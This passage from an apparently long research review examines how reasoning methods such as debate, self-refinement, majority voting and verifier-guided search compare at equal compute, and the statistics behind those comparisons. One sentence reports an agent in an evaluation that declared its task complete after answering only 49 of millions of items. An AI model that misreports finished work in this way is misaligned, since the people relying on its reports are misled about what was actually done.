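If seven methods were exactly as good as the baseline and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 30%. With 36 comparisons, it would be 84%.

The Holm correction limits this risk. Researchers sort the p-values, multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first corrected value above 0.05. With seven tests and smallest p-values of 0.004 and 0.009, the corrected values are 0.028 and 0.054, so only the first result remains significant.

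In Mirzaei's study, 15 of the 36 intervals excluded zero before correction. Ten remained significant after correcting within each combination of model and benchmark, and two after correcting across all 36. The first correction suits a claim about one model on one benchmark. A claim about the whole study needs the second, because the first still allows up to a 26% chance of at least one false alarm across the six combinations, if they are independent.

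The six combinations aren't fully independent, however, because all three models answered the same 150 questions from each benchmark. An unusual draw of questions could affect all three in the same way.

### Thirty runs of ten methods

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) measured how much scores change between runs. The researchers ran ten methods 30 times each on six tasks, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The tasks were the Game of 24, Python programming, questions that require several documents, college science, very hard expert questions, and sonnet writing. Each task had 50 to 109 questions, which stayed the same in every run.

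On HotpotQA, the task with several documents, the best method was ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as looking up a document. The runner-up was Fleet of Agents, which searches with many partial solutions at once and copies the promising ones. ReAct scored higher in 77% of head-to-head runs, so a comparison based on one run of each method would have a 23% chance of showing a tie or the wrong order. If scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each method would raise the chance of ReAct scoring higher to about 95%.

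That figure is for one close pair of methods on one task. Fleet of Agents averaged 45.5% across all six tasks, and a breadth-first Tree of Thoughts averaged 41.5%. The paper's text describes their intervals as overlapping, but its table lists 45% to 46% and 40% to 42%, which do not overlap. Thirty runs were therefore enough to separate the two methods on these questions. The typical 95% interval for a method was about 5 points wide after three runs, 2.3 after ten and 1.7 after thirty.

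Potamitis and colleagues also analysed the variance in scores on individual questions. Differences between tasks, methods and questions, including their interactions, explained about 68% of it. Repeat effects, which raise or lower a whole run, explained only 1.2%, so a run was rarely good or bad throughout.

A method may still have answered the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Most of that variation falls within the 24.8% that the analysis left unexplained. Such changes largely cancel out over 100 questions, so rerun noise is small compared with the differences between tasks and questions, but it can still reorder methods with similar scores.

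Cost also varied between runs, typically differing from the method's average by about 1% for self-consistency and 10% for ReAct, so a cost estimate from a single run can be inaccurate too.

Rewriting the prompts and the programs that read the answers made a much larger difference than rerunning.

| Method | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.6% | 31.3% |
| Chain of thought | 27.6% | 39.8% |
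| Self-consistency | 22.8% | 41.0% |
| Reflexion | 28.2% | 41.1% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fleet of Agents | 45.8% | 54.6% |

Self-consistency was 4.8 points behind a single chain with the original prompts and 1.2 points ahead with the improved ones. The intervals were about equally wide. You can't detect a faulty prompt or answer parser from error bars, because every run repeats the same fault.

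### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Potamitis and colleagues also ran three of the methods on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied between runs about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Two of the nine method-task combinations were uninformative because the method always scored 0% or 100%. Fleet of Agents also makes random choices outside the model, but that can't explain the variation in the other two methods.

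One likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding.

The order of addition can depend on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs that share the work, and the number of requests the server processes together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding then picks a different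 word in each set-up, and the rest of the solution can diverge.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | BF16 | FP32 (32-bit numbers) |
|---|---|---|
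| AIME 2024, 30 questions | 9.2 points | 0 |
| MATH-500, 500 questions | 1.0 | 0.1 |

On MATH-500, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of these changes cancelled out over the 500 questions. Answer length also varied in BF16, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across set-ups for the same AIME question, which is a serious problem for any comparison at equal compute.

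Running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Users of a commercial API can't control how many other requests the server handles at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a 2025 fix by Thinking Machines Lab that makes results independent of batch size but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. Results can still differ between types of GPU.

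Mirzaei assumed that methods run at temperature 0 give the same results every time. This may not hold even on a single machine, because the server handled up to 32 requests at once.

### Ten seeds on thirty questions

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on small mathematics contests, where one question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Each model ran with 20 random seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling. The text reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but the 15 is probably the range from the lowest to the highest score, because the table of results lists standard deviations below 9 for the 2024 AIME and usually below 2 for MATH-500. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

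*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends at least ten seeds for small tests, which mainly reduces the effect of variation between runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For 30 questions at that accuracy, a single run has a standard error of 8.3 points, so variation between runs accounts for about a third of the variance. Averaging ten runs lowers the standard error only to about 6.9 points, because the test still has just 30 questions.

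Hochlehnert and colleagues used ten seeds to re-test models that other teams had made by training this model further. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their standard deviations and cover only the variation between reruns.

| Model | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 ± 4.1 points | 2.4 ± 5.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 5.1 | 8.0 ± 4.2 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain is more convincing, particularly because it also appeared on a second set of 30 questions. These experiments compare trained models rather than reasoning methods, but the same noise affects any method tested on the AIME.

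### What the main studies could detect

In their 2024 comparison at equal budgets, Wang and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of five benchmarks and reported no confidence intervals. Scaling Mirzaei's paired standard errors to 100 questions gives margins of about plus or minus 3 to 8 points, so a two- or three-point lead for voting over debate on one benchmark could easily be due to chance. A consistent lead across benchmarks is better evidence because each benchmark has its own questions. Testing another model on the same questions adds less.

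Larger differences can be trusted. In the re-test of the Game of 24 with GPT-4, tree search led a hundred chains of thought by 20 percentage points. Even without pairing the results by puzzle, the 95% interval for that lead runs from 7 to 33 points. But the drop of four puzzles when GPT-3.5 did the rating instead cannot be statistically significant.

Mirzaei's paired standard errors on 150 questions ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with a median of 2.6. Mirzaei concludes that the study can identify differences of about five to six points. A measured difference must be roughly that large to be significant before correction, but a true difference of 5.1 points would fail to reach significance about half the time.

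Miller's formula gives a stricter limit. A true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 7.3 points here, for a study to detect it 80% of the time. If the result must also pass the strictest step of a Holm correction for seven methods, the limit rises to about 9 points.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more questions. Miller's example gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but its stated assumptions give about 730, because pairing at a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance instead of reducing it by a third. With Mirzaei's median error, the number is about 880. GSM8K has enough test questions to detect a 3-point difference, but MATH-500 doesn't.

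By Miller's formula, the intervals already include the randomness of individual answers, because each question's result came from a random draw. Mirzaei's warning that they leave out rerun noise is therefore too pessimistic. They miss only shifts that affect a whole run, such as a change of hardware. Potamitis and colleagues found a repeat effect of 1.2%, which suggests that such shifts are usually small, at least on one provider's servers.

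### No significant difference is not equality

A result can miss significance because two methods are equally good or because the test was too small. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They call the methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. Using a 95% interval is slightly stricter.

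None of these three differences from Mirzaei's study is significant:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's pick against a vote on the same eight answers, 7B, MATH-500 | −1.3 | −4.7 to +2.0 | yes |
| Debate against self-consistency at equal cost, 3B, GSM8K | −2.3 | −6.5 to +1.7 | no |
| Debate against self-consistency at equal cost, 1.5B, MATH-500 | −5.6 | −11.5 to +0.2 | no |

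With a margin of 5 points, only the first pair counts as equivalent, and with a margin of 3 points none does. The last interval includes losses of more than 11 points, so it would be wrong to call debate equal to voting there. The 5-point margin is only an illustration, since in a real test researchers have to set the margin before anyone sees the results.

Showing that two methods are about equally accurate takes a large test. With Mirzaei's median error, and if the methods are truly equal, a test needs nearly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that they differ by less than 3 points. A developer who wants to switch to a cheaper method only needs to rule out a loss of 3 points or more, which takes about 700 questions.

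## Which methods still win when compute is equal?

In most comparisons at matched budgets since 2024, debate and self-correction did no better than a vote among independent answers, and often did worse. Search guided by a separately trained verifier has the clearest evidence of beating a vote. Two other studies, one of debate and mixture-of-agents and one of stepwise refinement, also report wins over voting, but with weaker controls.

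### The first matched comparison

In 2024, Wang and colleagues capped each method at 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Within that cap, self-consistency sampled 20 reasoning chains, debate ran six copies of the model for three rounds, and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections in between. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models, and the tests were GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (questions that apply university-level theorems), CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA.

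Self-consistency generally scored highest on four of the five tests and tied on HotpotQA, while Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three methods. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with prompts that ask for a plan first or break the question into smaller ones. The chains these prompts produce are still independent, so they can be combined by voting. On HotpotQA, a vote among plan-first chains beat a vote among ordinary ones. Progressive-hint prompting, which makes each attempt depend on the last by feeding earlier answers back as hints, did worst of these prompting methods.

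To explain debate's shortfall, Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers in each round, which is zero when all copies agree and highest when they all differ. Entropy fell with every round, and they suggest that the copies draw one another towards the same wrong answer. But entropy would also fall if the copies converged on the right answer, so this measurement can't distinguish harmful from useful agreement.

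### Thirty-six comparisons on small models

Mirzaei compared each method with the self-consistency curve at the number of tokens the method actually generated. The table gives the differences in percentage points for the three Qwen2.5 models. Asterisks mark significant differences after correction within each column.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
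|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, always retrying | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-eight, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Reflexion as published | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Plan first, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
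| One greedy chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

None of the 36 differences is significantly positive, and ten are significantly negative. Only the losses of 14.1 and 10.1 points remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The study did not test debate with the 7-billion-parameter model, so its evidence against debate comes from four comparisons with very small models, none of them significant.

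All 18 differences in the first three rows are negative, and Mirzaei concludes that methods lose when the model has to judge or rewrite its own work. However, Mirzaei chose this grouping after seeing the results, and the comparisons share questions and baselines, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 independent confirmations would be.

The published version of Reflexion had small leads with the smallest model, but its retry loop never ran there, so these are not evidence that reflection helps. The leads disappeared with the 3-billion-parameter model, which did retry, and the version that always retries lost in all six settings.

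### Judging against counting

The prompts or the way Mirzaei matched the budgets may still explain these losses. Best-of-N allows a cleaner test, because Mirzaei also counted votes among the same eight answers that the model had chosen from, so only the last step differed. The last two columns, calculated from Mirzaei's percentages, show how many of the 150 questions only one of the two rules got right.

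| Model and test | Model picks | Vote | Only the pick right | Only the vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 2 | 4 |

Letting the model pick lost between 1.3 and 17.3 points. The loss was significant in all four settings below 7 billion parameters, but not in either of the two at 7 billion.

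The gap narrows mainly because the larger model's pick agrees with the vote more often. The two differed on 30 GSM8K questions with the smallest model, 17 with the middle one and 8 with the largest. Mirzaei predicts that the model's pick won't overtake the vote in still larger models unless it becomes right in more than half of the disagreements that affect the score. That condition is correct, but the data provide little evidence about whether larger models will meet it. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods score differently on only 11 questions, and the model's pick won 3 of them. If each method were equally likely to win each question, the model's pick would win 3 or fewer about 11% of the time.

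Part of the loss may come from the judging prompt, which lists all eight solutions at once. The smallest model picked the first one about three-quarters of the time. Mirzaei didn't test whether scoring each solution separately would work better.

### Debate on more models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

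| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on the last three tests, and a paper without the fourth column could have reported a clear success. But debate was only level with the vote on the first three tests and did significantly worse on the fourth. The two methods generated nearly the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. A comparison at equal total tokens would have matched debate against a vote among about 30 answers.

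All 23 models answered the same 100 questions per test, so the 2.3-point deficit on CommonSenseQA could partly reflect that set of questions. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates had overflowed the server's context window without an error message. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points overall before they fixed this, and was level with it afterwards. An undetected technical fault can therefore cause a loss as large as many reported in this literature.

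Exchanging answers did raise accuracy in teams that mixed different models, from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, but further exchanges, up to five rounds, added nothing. Models changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. With the same budget, however, debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models, across 80 mixed teams of three (95% interval for the difference, −1.61 to −0.52).

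*Think More or Read More?* also found debate and self-consistency nearly tied. At six token budgets, debate's margin over self-consistency ranged from −0.40 to +0.67 points, and the largest margin was well within its error of 1.22. In separate tests with two 7-billion-parameter models, debate beat a single long chain by 0.2 to 9.9 points. Self-consistency had the same advantage, so the gain came from making several attempts rather than from communication.

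Letting copies of a model read one another's work can give worse results than letting each copy revise alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three small models either corrected their own answers in isolation or debated for three rounds. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, a Qwen model scored 61.0% with isolated correction, using 5,396 tokens, and 58.8% with debate, using 18,240. A Ministral model scored 48.3% with isolated correction and 20.7% with debate, which again used more than twice as many tokens. The budgets aren't equal, but debate scored lower despite using more tokens, so the result favours isolated correction over debate, though it doesn't show that correction beats voting.

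### One agent against a team

Tran and Kiela asked whether a single call could replace a whole team of agents. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The questions came from FRAMES and from MuSiQue, another test that requires combining facts. The single agent received the whole allowance of thinking tokens, and each of five team designs had to divide it:

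- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and one agent after another solves them.
- **Subtasks:** agents work on separate parts in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and test.

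| Cap on thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The 1,000-token row gives the best evidence because the open models often used close to that cap. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 scored 26.0% as a single agent with 916 tokens, 22.9% as a sequential team with 907, and 22.4% in debate with 1,000. The distilled Llama model scored 40.7% alone and 31.5% in debate, even though debate used nearly twice as many tokens.

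With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over three of the designs almost disappears, but the cap no longer keeps token use equal. On MuSiQue, Qwen3's debates used three times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored lower. With a cap of 100 tokens, the models barely reason, and Tran and Kiela exclude that row.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at every token cap, contrary to the paper's conclusion. At 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Asking the single agent to compare several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Requested budgets don't control how many tokens Gemini actually uses, so it isn't clear whether debate won because of a better procedure or more thinking.

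The study does not include majority voting. Its closest equivalent, the ensemble, relies on a judge, which is the weak point in Mirzaei's experiment. Debate may also have been at a disadvantage, because the published prompt for the critics contains the opponent's answer but not the question. A critic that sees only this prompt can hardly check the answer.

### Does information theory favour a single agent?

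Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that a single agent should win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since agents produce M from C, M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This rule, called the data processing inequality, also limits error rates. Anyone who can predict Y from M can do at least as well from C, because they can produce M from C and then apply the same method.

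The inequality is correct, but it describes a reader who makes perfect use of C. Chain of thought would be useless to such a reader, because a model writes its chain from the question and so adds no information about the answer beyond what the question contains. Real models still answer far better after writing a chain, because it makes the answer easier to work out. Messages between agents could help in the same way.

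The argument also doesn't fit the experiment's five designs, because in each one the agent that gives the final answer reads the original question as well as the messages. All the reasoning, whether by one agent or several, derives from that question, so a perfect reader would do equally well in either case and the theory predicts a tie. The inequality also doesn't include token budgets.

Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models use their context imperfectly. To test what happens when models use it less well, they corrupted Qwen3's reasoning text before the model gave its answer. The single agent was ahead when 30% of the text was masked or replaced by random tokens, but the sequential team was ahead at 70%. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead, the team never gained a clear lead. The inequality permits a reversal like the one at 70% but doesn't predict it.

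Their error analysis shows more directly how much gets lost between agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 MuSiQue questions. The right answer appeared in the team's reasoning for only 23 of these, so losing a finished answer before the final step can't explain most of these errors. Losing an intermediate fact could still explain some of them.

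### Where more elaborate methods win

Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite ranking with Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, where debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. They compared each method's best configuration at budgets up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain, rather than runs that used equal compute. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten chains, so the unequal compute is less of a problem for this comparison.

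Mixture-of-agents also did well with little compute. It scored 70.1% with four calls, three for initial answers and one to combine them, while the best vote scored 68.7% with ten. Combining can in principle beat voting because the last call includes the reasoning behind each answer, so the model can choose a well-argued minority answer. The leads are small for a test of 1,000 questions, and picking the best of many configurations inflates them somewhat.

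Consistent with the negative results, the study also found that self-refinement scored below a single chain despite using more compute, and that the best debates always had just two rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets of up to three times that of a single chain.

Sharma and Chopra report much larger gains for a different method, refinement, in which the model repeatedly continues and checks its own reasoning and the program then combines the answers from all steps. They tested five open models, from GPT-OSS-20B to Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model was run with three, six and nine steps. Refinement beat parallel voting in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and step count, tied in one and lost in one.

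The main experiment gave both methods the same cap of 4,096 tokens per step, but did not match the tokens they used. The cap may have caused part of refinement's lead. An independent chain that reaches 4,096 tokens stops without an answer, whereas a refining model is told to continue and can finish in the next step. The results fit this explanation. With six steps, refinement led by an average of 19 and 25 points on the two AIME contests, whose problems often need long solutions, but by only 4 points on GPQA-Diamond. The largest lead was 46.7 points on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with refinement and 30.0% with voting. Counting the unfinished answers would test the explanation.

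Some figures also differ between tables. For GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME with six steps, the main table lists 60.0%, but in a second table none of the seven ways of combining the steps scores above 50.0%. If the entropy-weighted scores from the second table replace those in the main table, refinement still wins 28 of the 30 cases with six or nine steps and ties the other two.

In a smaller experiment, Sharma and Chopra forced Qwen3-30B to use equal numbers of tokens on GPQA-Diamond. Refinement led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. This is the best evidence for refinement, though it covers only one model and one test.

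Search with a trained verifier has firmer support. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Their method, Subpool Selection, keeps old partial solutions so that the search can return to them. In each round it draws a random subset of the partial solutions and extends the highest-scoring ones in that subset. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests with Qwen2.5 7B.

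| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 32 | 50.2% | 24,949 |
| Best of 32, picked by verifier | 52.6% | 24,865 |
| Beam search | 52.1% | 35,254 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.4% | 28,297 |
| Subpool Selection | 54.7% | 16,314 |

Subpool Selection beat the vote by 4.5 points with 35% fewer generated tokens. The lead was nearly the same on the 500 questions of MATH-500 alone, so it didn't come from the very small contests included in the average. With Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, the method led by 3.4 points with about half the tokens.

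These counts leave out the computation the verifier uses to read tokens. If the verifier reads every generated token once, it does about as much arithmetic as the 7-billion-parameter generator, and the total for Subpool Selection rises to the equivalent of roughly 33,000 generated tokens, more than the vote used. Measured running time is a better guide, and Subpool Selection also kept its advantage on MATH-500 by that measure.

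Monte Carlo tree search scored below the vote, so search alone isn't enough. Kim and colleagues describe verifier-guided tree search of this kind as consistently more accurate than best-of-N, but their own comparison was with beam search.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared three methods, each limited to 960 generated tokens: a single greedy chain, a vote among three chains of up to 320 tokens each, and a seven-call debate involving two agents and a moderator.

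| Model and test | Greedy | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate wins one of the four rows, MuSiQue, but it used far more tokens there than voting did. The median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate used between 422 and 518. The vote could have included a dozen or more answers instead of three if it had used as many tokens as the debate.

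The GSM8K rows may mostly reflect the token limits on each call. Debaters had 192 tokens for their first answer, but the chains in Mirzaei's GSM8K runs averaged nearly 300. Hu and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result with Ministral to temperature, but the 320-token limit could also be a cause, particularly as some chains had no readable answer.

The experiment's most useful result is that, with Llama on MuSiQue, debate beat the vote only on questions where all three votes differed, scoring 35% against 16%. The experiment didn't test drawing more samples for those questions, which is the natural alternative. Debate also corrected some unanimous wrong votes. According to the abstract, these made up 66% of the cases that debate corrected, but the results by level of agreement imply 17 of 47, or 36%. The figure reaches 66% only if two-to-one votes are also counted.

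### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three open models | cap on calls or total tokens | voting ahead on four tests, level on one |
| Mirzaei | 1.5B to 7B | generated tokens used | 0 of 36 better than voting, 10 worse |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models | number of answers | debate level on three tests, behind on one |
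| Tran and Kiela | 30B, 70B, Gemini 2.5 | cap on thinking tokens | single agent ahead by 3.0 to 8.5 points at 1,000 tokens |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 70B | range of estimated running time | debate +1.3 points, mixture-of-agents +2.7 |
| Sharma and Chopra | five open models, 20B and larger | cap on tokens per step | refinement ahead in 43 of 45 cases |
| Tran and colleagues | 3B to 7B | nothing fixed; generated tokens reported | verifier-guided search +4.5 points with fewer tokens |
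| Hu and colleagues | two 8B models | cap on generated tokens | voting ahead in two of four cases, debate and a greedy chain in one each |

**Quality of feedback** is the best-supported explanation. When Qwen2.5 7B picked among its own answers on MATH-500, it scored 1.3 points below a majority vote. When the trained verifier picked among 32 answers from the same model on the same benchmark, it scored 3.1 points above a majority vote. The experiments used different numbers of answers and questions, but both compared picking with voting at nearly equal generation compute. Mirzaei also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model trained to verify answers beat majority voting at about this size. The Game of 24 results fit this explanation too, since GPT-4 can often judge correctly whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. However, a trained verifier has learned from labelled solutions,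 so its success doesn't show that a model can improve its answers by criticising itself.

The matching rule clearly explains some of the disagreement. It means that Hu and colleagues' one win for debate is not good evidence for the method, and it explains why teams catch up with Tran and Kiela's single agent at high caps. It may also explain much of Sharma and Chopra's largest gains. It can't easily explain Wunderlich and colleagues' result, because estimated running time includes the text that debaters reread, which should put debate at a disadvantage.

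Saturation of voting could explain that result. Once extra votes stop helping, a method that uses compute differently needs only a small gain to win. In Wunderlich and colleagues' test, self-consistency levelled off at about ten chains, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest budget. *Think More or Read More?* offers weak support, with debate slightly behind at the three smallest budgets and slightly ahead at the three largest, but all of those differences are within the noise. Wang and colleagues saw no such crossover with up to 20 calls. Running voting and mixture-of-agents on several tests with well over 20 chains' worth of compute would show whether saturation is the explanation.

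**Task type** does not reliably predict whether debate wins. Debate won on MuSiQue with one 8-billion-parameter model and lost with another, and it beat voting on MMLU-Pro but tied on MMLU. Harder questions don't consistently favour debate either. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra compute of all kinds added 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 on easy ones, a benefit that also applies to voting. In Mirzaei's run with the smallest model, debate was 0.9 points above the voting curve on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 7.1 below it on the hardest, but these groups contain only 38 and 82 problems.

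**Model strength** affects how well models judge answers, at least up to 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't clearly affect how well they revise them. Self-Refine lost 6.3 points on MATH-500 with both the smallest and the largest of Mirzaei's models, and self-refinement failed with Wunderlich and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model. Sharma and Chopra's newer models did gain from refinement, but their prompts, length limits and way of combining answers also differed, so the gain can't be credited to the models alone. There is little evidence on stronger systems. Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini versions, and both the single agent and the sequential team improved with newer versions. The single agent usually stayed slightly ahead, but thinking was unlimited, so the comparison didn't hold compute equal.

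## When is equal compute the wrong standard?

Comparing methods at equal compute shows whether a technique such as criticism or search adds anything to repeated sampling. A company choosing a system needs a broader comparison, because it can also switch to another model. An evaluator testing whether a model could break into a computer network needs a large compute budget, because the model may fail with a small one even if it could succeed with more.

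| What someone wants to know | What to compare | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method's idea help? | methods on the same model | compute used |
| What should a user deploy? | any model with any method | money or waiting time |
| How much can a model do at most? | one model at many budgets | nothing; report the whole curve |

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several ways to summarise a curve of score against spending, including the score at a fixed cost, the score where the curve levels off, the cost of reaching a fixed score, and the score net of cost.

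Which of two systems is better can depend on whether we compare them at equal cost, by their highest accuracy or by their value to a buyer. Suppose system A solves 60% of tasks at $1 per task and gains nothing from more spending, while system B solves 40% at $1 and 80% at $10. A is better at $1 per task, but B has the higher maximum accuracy. A buyer should prefer B at $10 if a solved task is worth more than $45, because B then solves 20 percentage points more tasks for an extra $9 per task, and $9 / 0.20 = $45.

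### Objections to strict matching

One objection is that a fixed budget can stop a method before its advantage appears. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the ten runs produced at least one correct answer more often than the single run did at budgets of about 219,000 tokens and above. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks, the ten runs did better only once the budget reached somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens.

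A test at 10 million tokens would have favoured the single run on SWE-Bench Pro, but comparing whole curves at equal compute avoids this problem.

Hitting a token limit doesn't prove that a larger one would help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit made almost no difference. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) set a limit of 5 million tokens, and some agents improved substantially once the limit no longer ended their runs. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent stopped on its own. One agent declared its task complete after answering 49 of millions of items, with almost all of its budget unused.

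A second objection is that strict matching counts compute that would otherwise sit idle. Extra parallel chains add little waiting time for a single user, so counting all their tokens can overstate the burden they add. Waiting time is a fairer measure in this case, but voting can use the idle compute too, so a more elaborate parallel method still has to beat voting over as many chains as can run in the same time.

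### Can a cheap model with extra compute replace a strong one?

SELF-POT, an October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures inference costs in dollars. It has 350 tasks, fixed before any of the methods were run: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 tasks that an agent solves with terminal commands. It compares Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, with five models that have lower token prices (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5).

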